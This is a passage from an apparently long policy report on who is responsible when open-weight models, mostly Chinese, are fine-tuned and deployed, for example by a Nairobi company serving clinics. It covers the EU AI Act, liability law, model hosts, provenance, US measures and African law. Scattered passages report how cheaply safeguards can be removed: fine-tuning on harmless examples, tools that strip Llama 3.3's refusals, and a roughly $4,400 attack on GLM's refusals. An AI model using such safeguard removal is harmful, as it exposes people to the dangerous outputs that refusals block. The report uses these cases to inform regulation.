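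The researchers tested Chinese models, and models built on them, from ten companies and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and the same report found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking followed the party line far less in English than in Chinese. Colville and colleagues think that search access matters too. Kimi K2 Thinking gave more balanced answers on some subjects on Moonshot's own website, where it could search the internet, than when they ran the published weights offline. A clinic that runs a model offline to protect patients' data would also be using it without search access.

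Developers who adapt a model can add their own political limits. According to the report, Indian companies built assistants on DeepSeek that refused questions about Prime Minister Modi's democratic record. A university in the United Arab Emirates adapted Qwen2.5, and the adapted model gave the facts about alleged abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. Users cannot easily tell whether a limit came from the Chinese developer or was added locally.

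This is unlikely to affect answers about a child's medicine. It matters more for a school tutor, a news summariser or a government information line, where a wrong answer about history or a neighbouring country's rights record would look like any other answer. Under the permissive licences that many Chinese developers use, a company does not have to tell its customers which base model it started from. Colville and colleagues say that whoever adapts the model is solely responsible for removing the slant, which takes money and a knowledge of Chinese politics that few small companies have. A five-person team could at least ask its assistant the same 20 sensitive questions in English, Swahili and Chinese, and compare the answers.

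## When does European law treat a fine-tuner as the provider?

The European Union (EU) has the most explicit answer so far to who is accountable for a model after a company abroad has retrained it, a question Chinese law does not settle. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts the main duties on the provider, the party that develops a model or an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Act that people can fine-tune one model into another, but did not specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission, the EU's executive, relies on them when it enforces the Act.

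### The one-third rule

The guidelines cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much computing, so most of the open models that African companies adapt qualify.

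A fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Few fine-tuners could judge this themselves, so the Commission adds an indicative test of whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing as training the original model did.

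Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a base model. A fine-tuner who does not know this figure and cannot estimate it compares the compute used for fine-tuning with a fixed threshold instead. For most models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². For base models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

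The Commission's formula for estimating the computing is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token counts again each time the model trains on it. Suppose the Nairobi company trains a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or several hundred books' worth of text. That takes about 6 × 14 billion × 100 million, or 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The fallback threshold is roughly 4,000 times higher. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100, a common Nvidia graphics card, a single card would finish the company's training in about five hours and would need more than two years to reach the threshold.

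The main test is usually even harder to meet. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text. The Commission's examples include a model with 1.7 billion weights that its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens. To become that model's provider, a fine-tuner would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens, which is 120,000 times the Nairobi company's data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

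Under *Recital 109* of the Act, a fine-tuner who counts as a provider has duties only for the modification, and small firms may comply in simplified ways. The fine-tuner must document its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. It must also appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If the base model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner has the further duties of notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks it finds and reporting serious incidents.

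### What the Commission wanted to catch

A fine-tuner can estimate computing use in a few minutes, but nobody has a quick way to measure a significant change in capability. The Commission expects a modification on this scale to change the model enough that authorities and customers need new documentation, and to use enough data to raise copyright concerns. A relative threshold treats small and large models alike, because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model. The Commission calls computing an imperfect proxy, concedes that few modifications may meet the test now, and says it may change its approach.

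These are good reasons if the aim is to identify companies that have in effect made a new model, but they do not help with safeguards. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the training took about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 14 million times below the fallback threshold. The free software that the Financial Times used to strip Llama 3.3 of its safeguards does no training, so its users would never come near any compute threshold.

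A fine-tuner below the threshold also has no duty to repeat the developer's safety tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the model in use differs more from the tested model with each generation of derivatives.

The Commission could still act against someone who removes a model's safeguards, because the one-third test is only indicative and the underlying principle includes a change in systemic risk. But the FAQ treats the one-third figure as the condition itself, as does The Stack's report on the Commission's press briefing, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The systemic-risk argument would also work only for the most advanced models, because the Act attributes systemic risk only to them. It would not cover someone who removes the safeguards from a model with eight billion weights and uses it for fraud.

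The original provider could still be responsible for small changes to the most advanced models. The Commission argues that duties should move to a fine-tuner above the threshold because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen so large a change. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including cheap removal of refusals, and allow for them in its own risk assessment. This could matter for the largest Chinese models. On ChinaTalk's figures, the biggest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2026, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer of an ordinary Qwen model does not have to make such an assessment. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Kontosis, who argues that the Act puts obligations on developers but leaves responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved.

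### Other places to draw the line

Four months before the guidelines came out, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) suggested in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. The amount of computing used is easy to measure, and a threshold based on it largely spares small firms, but it tracks risk poorly. *Beyond Training* also lists ways around computing thresholds, such as building on smaller or existing models or letting a model calculate for longer when it answers.

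Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose asking up to three questions. The first is whether the law already regulates the original model. If it does, the second is whether the fine-tuner significantly altered its safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly. If they did not, the third is whether they have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk, for example because the original developer warned against it or because the new model is much better at dangerous tasks. If the answer to the second or third question is yes, the fine-tuner would register with an authority and show that the risk is still acceptable or that they have dealt with it.

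This proposal would cover the American start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, if the law regulated GLM-5.3 at all. It would spare a Nairobi company that weakened its model without knowing it. However, a company that never tests its model will never know, so the word "knowingly" favors careless teams over careful ones. Williams and colleagues also recommend voluntary guidance for fine-tuners, which would make it harder for them to plead ignorance. They concede that many of the duties a law could put on the original developer, such as monitoring modifications and revoking access, are impractical for open models.

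In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg keep a computing threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a change creates a new risk or makes an existing one worse. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they class writing instructions for the model, connecting it to a set of documents and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications. Substantial ones include heavier fine-tuning, jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This approach covers the removal of safeguards, which the Commission's test misses. But developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models safer, so a team that repaired its model that way could take on more duties than one that left the damage alone.

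In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used cost as well as computing power to decide when a fine-tuner became a developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuner who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the result would have remained a derivative of the original. Before release, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

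California's bill set a computing threshold close to the EU's, at 30% of the minimum for a covered model. The main difference was that below this threshold, California would have held the original developer responsible for derivatives, whereas the EU does so, at most, for models with systemic risk. Developers of open models had good reason to fear such a duty. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would not have covered an assistant built on a small Qwen model.

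### When a developer keeps its model out of Europe

A company can also become the provider of a model it has changed little or not at all. If a developer outside the EU publishes a model, and the Nairobi company builds it into an assistant that it sells to a clinic in Lisbon, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market. The original developer is then its provider, even though it never offered the model in Europe.

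The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU, including the use of its model inside other companies' products. The Nairobi company then becomes the provider of the model as well as the assistant, and no computing threshold applies. It would have to document training it did not do and summarise data it has never seen. The rule that limits a fine-tuner's paperwork to its own changes may not help, because the company's duties here do not come from modifying the model. Before building for a European customer, it should therefore check the base model's licence for a clause about the EU. Apache 2.0 has no such clause.

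### What open licences exempt

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission accepts restrictions that protect public safety if they are proportionate, but rejects separate commercial licences and conditions that depend on the number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because it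 requires a separate agreement for large hosts.

The Commission reasons that publishing a model makes it transparent, but this is only partly true for a fine-tuner, and a duty to hand over documentation would have helped. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic study of the Act, lists open-source models and fine-tuning among the areas where unclear scope may create loopholes.

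### Modifying a high-risk system

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The strictest of these rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan or which emergency patients to treat first. A company that builds a high-risk system and sells it in the EU under its own name is the system's provider, however little it changed the model inside. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a practitioners' guide, therefore has separate tests for when a company that modifies AI becomes the provider of a high-risk system and when it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model.

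Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail, where relevant. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital supplier that planned monthly retraining could therefore retrain without substantially modifying the system, while a reseller that retrained the same system on its own data might become the provider.

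The test for whether a modified system needs a new assessment has no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Even a drop that large does not automatically settle the question, which is a legal one. But anyone applying the test has to look at what changed in the product. Under the one-third rule, that change would not matter if the fine-tuning had used little compute.

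These duties do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Once they apply, a provider will have to declare how accurate its system is. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that when a provider retrains its system, the declared figure should describe the training recipe, because test results for one file do not describe the next. Fraser and colleagues found random variation between fine-tunes, which supports this.

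### Who pays for harm

The AI Act lets authorities punish companies but does not give an injured patient a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to do so for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property, even if it was not careless. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A contract or licence cannot remove the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the disclaimers in Apache 2.0 would not protect the manufacturer.

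Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This second definition does not depend on how much computing power the fine-tuner used. A fine-tuner could therefore be liable as a manufacturer without having the duties of a provider.

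Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that a new provider under the Act is always a new manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa. Their own test for substantial modification would make this workable because it is based on risk. If courts instead applied the Commission's one-third rule to the directive, almost no fine-tuner would count as a manufacturer through modification, and a victim would have to sue a developer that had no part in the change. The directive's wording gives courts little reason to adopt that rule, particularly as the Commission's guidelines are not binding and do not address liability.

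The modification test matters most when one company alters another's finished product. The Nairobi company builds and sells its own assistant, so it would be the manufacturer anyway. If a patient in Lisbon received a wrong dose, she could sue both the company and whoever imported the assistant into the EU.

Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity is exempt. This protects a volunteer who compresses a Qwen model and uploads it. Alibaba's position is less certain because it gives the weights away but sells access to Qwen through its cloud business. Courts will have to decide whether that makes the release commercial. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for faults in that software. The Nairobi company could therefore have to pay for a mistake already in the base model and have nobody to recover the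 money from.

The company could at least find out where the fault came from. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping an unmodified copy of the base model and asking both versions the same question. If only the fine-tuned model gives the wrong dose, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. This is easy with open weights because the company has its own copy of the original, whereas a closed provider may have replaced or withdrawn that version.

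### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply.

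The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission has not named its recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. This second set matters more for builders in Africa, because anyone can read a published summary, including a hospital in Nairobi that European regulators do not protect.

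*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Neither Mondaq nor Uuk mentions a fine or any action against a company that only fine-tuned a model. Uuk also describes an open letter asking the EU to check what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing they used. The one-third rule has the same weakness, since the fine-tuner does the calculation itself and may be wrong by up to 30%.

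Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider of breaking the rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes this channel, which is separate from the one for the public. A Kenyan company selling in Europe could probably use it to report that a model's developer had not published its training summary.

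### A company in Nairobi with customers in Europe

Whether EU law reaches an African company depends on where its customers are and what it sells them. The main cases are these.

| What the Nairobi company does | Its position under EU law |
|---|---|
| Sells its assistant only to Kenyan hospitals | Neither the AI Act nor the directive applies |
| Sells the assistant, built on Qwen, to a clinic in Lisbon | Provider of the assistant; Alibaba is the provider of the model |
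| Does the same with a model whose developer has excluded the EU | Provider of the assistant and of the model |
| Uses more than a third of the original computing and offers the new model in the EU | Provider of the modified model, with duties limited to its changes |
| Uploads a lightly fine-tuned model to Hugging Face for free | Normally no duties as a model provider |

The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. A Nairobi firm that scored loan applications for a Spanish bank on servers in Kenya would be covered. Since August 2026, any chatbot the firm offered to people in Europe would also have had to identify itself as a machine, whether or not it was high-risk.

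A European authority would struggle to collect a fine from a five-person company in Nairobi, so pressure is more likely to come from its customer, the Lisbon clinic. The clinic has its own legal duties and would want test results, instructions and a promise of compensation before signing. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests settling such responsibilities by contract, because the Act does not address who is responsible after fine-tuning. The company could give the same test results to its hospital in Nairobi at almost no extra cost, but European law does not require this, and a Kenyan patient harmed in Nairobi could not rely on the directive.

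## What can repositories and cloud hosts check or remove?

Repositories such as Hugging Face and ModelScope distribute model files, while cloud hosts run models for their customers. Either can refuse to supply a model even after its developer has published it, which is why officials in Washington spent much of 2026 discussing what to demand of hosts. Their powers are very different, because Hugging Face can't track a file after someone downloads it, while a cloud host processes every question its customers send to a model.

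### What each host can see and do

Hugging Face can scan a file for malicious code before anyone downloads it, attach a warning, require people to log in and accept conditions, or delete the file. Its content policy forbids illegal material and malicious software, and users can report files that break it. The site evidently does not treat a model's failure to refuse harmful requests as a breach, since it hosts thousands of uncensored models.

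Alibaba controls ModelScope, so it could withdraw a faulty Qwen model there. On Hugging Face, it can delete only the files in its own account. Compressed copies that volunteers have uploaded would stay until the volunteers or the site removed them.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argues that nobody is currently responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open weights. It calls on Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models. It also raises the question of whether Hugging Face should have to make basic integrity checks, since cloud companies and app stores already screen some of what they distribute. Such checks could catch a file with hidden malicious code, but not a Qwen derivative that no longer refuses harmful requests, because that file is sound as software.

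To find out how safe a derivative is, the repository would have to run it on test prompts. Testing every upload would be a large undertaking because so many new derivatives arrive every day. The repository could more easily test the few hundred that people download most and show the scores beside the download button. Han and Takahashi found that uploaders' descriptions do not predict how safe a fine-tune is, so even a crude score would give a small company information that the page now lacks.

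A cloud host can go further, because it can put filters around a model. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that testers cut the share of harmful requests refused by Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. A host's filter would still work on the altered model, since it checks the questions and answers without relying on the model's training. The host can also close a customer's account or stop offering a model. But these measures only affect customers who rent from it.

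### Huawei's service in South Africa

In May 2026 Huawei launched a service in South Africa that runs DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models for local businesses, according to UDN's *低成本、開放權重成優勢 非洲企業加速採用大陸AI模型*, a Taiwanese report on African companies' use of Chinese models. Customers pay by the amount of text processed and don't need their own graphics cards. The company presented the service to more than 60 developers at a workshop in Johannesburg, with guests from the mobile operator Vodacom and from SITA, the state's information technology agency. Huawei told the developers they could switch from a closed model in as little as five minutes and cut their costs by up to 60%, ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud introduces MaaS to SA developers* reports.

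A Huawei sales director also promised that the company never trains on customers' data and deletes all of it as soon as the service is complete. A hospital would welcome that, but if Huawei keeps the promise, it can block a dangerous request as it arrives but can't review a month of traffic for signs of fraud. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for this kind of review. Any host has to choose between deleting data immediately and keeping it for review, and a customer should ask which it does.

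Huawei sells the same kind of service elsewhere. The service launched in Egypt on 25 June 2026, and companies there can customise the models as well as run them, according to tech.africa's *Huawei Cloud launches MaaS for enterprise AI in Egypt* (2026). The Asia-Pacific version also covers fine-tuning and evaluation, according to a Huawei announcement in Malay Mail, *Huawei Cloud Introduces Token Service in Asia Pacific* (2026). A host that offers fine-tuning has the base model, the customer's training data and the finished derivative on its own servers, and no other party in the chain has all three. Huawei could ask a clinic's model the same few hundred harmful questions before and after fine-tuning and show the clinic the difference. This would cost little and reach small companies that have never heard of the problem.

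Renting also makes the customer dependent on the host, as tech.africa points out. Before fine-tuning on someone else's cloud, a company should check whether it can download the resulting file.

Many African customers choose open weights to avoid this arrangement and keep their data on their own machines, which also means that no host can check what the model is doing.

### How people record a model's ancestry, and how they lose it

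If Alibaba announced a fault in a Qwen model, a hospital would need to know whether its assistant was derived from that model. It would usually check the model card, the description that an uploader publishes with the model. On Hugging Face, the card has fields for the licence and the base model, and the site uses the base model field to link derivatives to the models they were made from. Uploaders fill in these fields themselves and can leave them blank. If someone copies only the weights to another site or builds them into a product, the card does not go with them.

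A second clue is the configuration file, a short text file that gives the type of model, the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Software needs these details to load the weights, so the file usually stays with them and is harder to lose than the first clue.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Outsiders who inspected the configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, Homeland Security News Wire reports. A matching configuration is strong evidence but not proof, since a company could take DeepSeek's published design and train new weights from scratch. Comparing the weights themselves would settle the matter, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values.

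A buyer in Tokyo who knew Rakuten AI 3.0 only as a Japanese model would have had no reason to read about DeepSeek's weaknesses. A ministry in Nairobi buying a model sold as Kenyan could easily miss its base model's weaknesses in the same way.

Outsiders can inspect a model only if they can access its files. Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, built its proprietary model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to a November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen describe how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

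Companies can check that a file is the one its developer published by comparing its hash with the developer's. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. The American delivery company DoorDash does this with its Chinese models, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The Nairobi company could do the same if it downloaded Alibaba's own file. If it used a volunteer's compressed copy, the hash would differ from Alibaba's, and the company couldn't tell from the hash whether the volunteer had only compressed the model or also tampered with it. A hash also can't identify the model a derivative came from, because every derivative has a new hash.

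It is difficult to measure how often a model's ancestry goes unrecorded. Hugging Face's two Qwen counts of March 2026 give a rough indication. They differ by roughly 87,000 models, which carried the Qwen name but were not counted as derivatives of the Qwen family proper. Some may be descendants whose uploaders left the ancestry field blank, though other differences in tagging could account for many of them. No comparable figure exists for models on private servers.

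DoorDash was able to tell the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. It said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses almost immediately. A large company can routinely keep such an inventory, and a five-person company could keep a single page listing the model file's name, source, hash, licence and download date.

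### What Washington proposed and what it adopted

The US Commerce Department drafted rules to limit Chinese open models in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. Officials considered public warnings, sanctions on the developers, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models.

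*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. This may be a later version of the July letter mentioned earlier. The three named companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Meta publishes its own. The Decoder notes that the other side has commercial interests too, because restrictions would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competition.

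Host liability would give cloud companies a strong reason to test models and filter their use. But a rule that applied only to Chinese models would not cover a Llama model stripped of its safeguards. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the milder proposal that the Commerce Department publish best practices for security testing by cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. Remler focuses on Chinese models, but hosts could apply the same tests to any model. He also wants the department to publish its own assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release. By June 2026 it had published three, all weeks or months late.

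In November, officials were discussing a lighter measure that would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service assistant uses Qwen, to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published in Hindustan Times, describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions. Airbnb responded that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved providers in the United States. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

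The House committees' report, published on 20 November, makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. Both would help a hospital in any country if software suppliers adopted them widely. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Uren finds their account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and prefers their proposal that the United States build its own competitive open models.

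| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force, by order of the Department of Homeland Security |
| Security duties and liability for American hosts | Under consideration in July; no sign of adoption |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models by companies | Under discussion |
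| Provenance standard, bill of materials and wider federal ban | Recommendations by two House committees |

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says that every restriction Congress had enacted by September worked through the government's own purchasing, and that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the order covering civilian agencies, which the committees want to extend to other Chinese developers. The rules leave gaps even within government. Reuters found in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations was running an Alibaba model.

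The annual defence bill, the year's last big bill, also seemed unlikely to settle the matter. On 3 December congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures on China to it, all concerning chips and the machines that make them (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The two Republican chairmen behind the House report will also lose their posts in January because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving through Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

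### Who loses when hosts withdraw

If Washington made American cloud companies liable and they dropped Chinese models, some African projects to build national AI systems would lose the model they had built on, because these projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants, as Sharma notes. A US order on American hosts would not bind Huawei and Alibaba, which would keep offering the same models from their own clouds. The Nairobi company would probably move to one of them, or to a small reseller with no filters.

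Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, made a similar point about American firms. He wrote that frightening the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models "will just drive startups to sketchier providers". He was predicting a strategy of vague warnings that would deter regulated companies, such as banks, from using those models. OpenAI would gain from that strategy, but his reasoning holds regardless of his motive.

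Sanctions on developers would have limited effect on models already in circulation. Zhipu is on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department register of foreign organisations to which American companies need a licence to export, but Curacel in Nigeria uses its GLM models and Huawei offers them in South Africa. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had added no developer to the list over claims that Chinese companies had trained models on the output of American ones.

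The US government can also pressure other governments directly. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day amid American pressure, according to Sharma. According to UDN, Reuters disclosed a draft State Department document under which countries that join China's World AI Cooperation Organization could be excluded from Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance. An African health ministry could thus lose access to chips or cloud services because of a diplomatic decision unrelated to its model's safety.

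Deleting a model would hinder a determined criminal much less, because anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere under another name. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model with a Chinese hacking tool to break into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. If the attacker rented the model from a cloud host, the host could have noticed and cut off access, but no host could have done so if the attacker ran a private copy. Pressure on hosts therefore works best on careless users and companies that want to stay legal, who are also the most likely to accept help with testing.

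### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the largest model repository, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to TNW. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download models, including Chinese ones, need chips to run them. Sharma thinks the same motive explains why Nvidia makes deals on national AI systems with governments that other American companies do not approach.

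But Nvidia also publishes its own open models, the Nemotron family, which compete with Qwen for the top of Hugging Face's lists. As the site's owner, it would control how downloads are counted, how search works and which warnings appear. It is also more exposed to pressure from the US government than Hugging Face was, since it needs permission to sell its best chips in China. In December, Congress was questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about its compliance with export rules. An official who wanted Chinese models removed or labelled might find it easier to ask Nvidia quietly than to seek a new law, and developers in Nairobi would have no formal way to object.

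The new owner could just as easily improve the site. Nvidia helped Gray Swan design safety tests for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and it has far more computing power than Hugging Face had to run such tests on popular derivatives. It could also require uploaders to declare a base model, and could check each declaration against the configuration file without using a graphics card.

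## Which laws in Africa and other developing regions reach an adapted model?

Alibaba and Hugging Face cannot inspect the copy of Qwen on the hospital's server in Nairobi, but the Kenyan state can, because the server, the hospital and the five-person company are all in Kenya. In December 2026, however, Kenya had no AI law setting out what its officials should check. South Africa had no AI law either, and Yilma and Wodajo found in Science and Public Policy that all but a few African states had yet to turn their AI strategies into legislation. Older laws on personal data, consumers, health and banking apply in part, but they mostly reach the local companies and rarely the foreign developer.

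### What the African Union asks for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is the nearest thing Africa has to a common plan. It advises governments to start with existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection, cybersecurity and competition, and to amend them where AI causes harm they do not cover. It then advises them to look for gaps. Two of its examples, standards for public bodies that buy AI and approval of AI as a medical device, apply directly to the Nairobi hospital.

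The strategy also recommends independent institutions that can enforce standards and offer redress, and public registers that list the AI systems in use and their incidents and include a way to complain. Such a register might be the only public record that the hospital uses an adapted model.

The strategy is not binding. In the foreword, the union's commissioner for infrastructure urges countries to write it into their own policies and laws more quickly. The strategy also proposes a regional ethics board to review research groups that want to build new large-scale systems. That review would not cover a company that fine-tunes a published model, and a foreign developer such as Alibaba would have no reason to apply to the board.

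The African Union has a binding treaty on personal data and cybersecurity, the Malabo Convention, but it covers only the states that have ratified it. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect data protection law to play a key part in regulating AI on the continent. The news site AlgeriaTech calls the union's AI strategy merely aspirational in any country without such a law.

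### Kenya's bill, policy and deadline

Among the countries that African developers mention most, Kenya came closest to having an AI law. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading in April 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes a new AI Commissioner who would sort systems into four levels of risk. The high-risk list includes healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment, so the hospital's assistant would probably have counted as high-risk.

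Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before use, keep their datasets and documentation, and let a qualified person override important decisions. Anyone who deployed such a system without the risk assessment could have faced a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also have been guilty.

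The digest has no separate category for fine-tuners. The law firm Oraro quotes the bill's definition of a deployer as anyone, other than a private individual, who puts an AI system into service or uses it under their own authority. The hospital fits that definition, and the Nairobi company would presumably have been the assistant's provider. Alibaba's position is much less clear. The Commissioner could have demanded information from "providers", but an official in Nairobi has no practical way to make a company in Hangzhou reply.

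In *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, published on the technology site Techweez, Ngugi (2026) objected that many Kenyan developers adapt models they did not build, and that the bill would have punished them for failing to produce training records that do not exist for them. Alibaba does have the records of Qwen's training, but the objection holds because a Kenyan company that adapts Qwen cannot get them. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring each company to document only its own changes, as the EU does for fine-tuners who count as providers.

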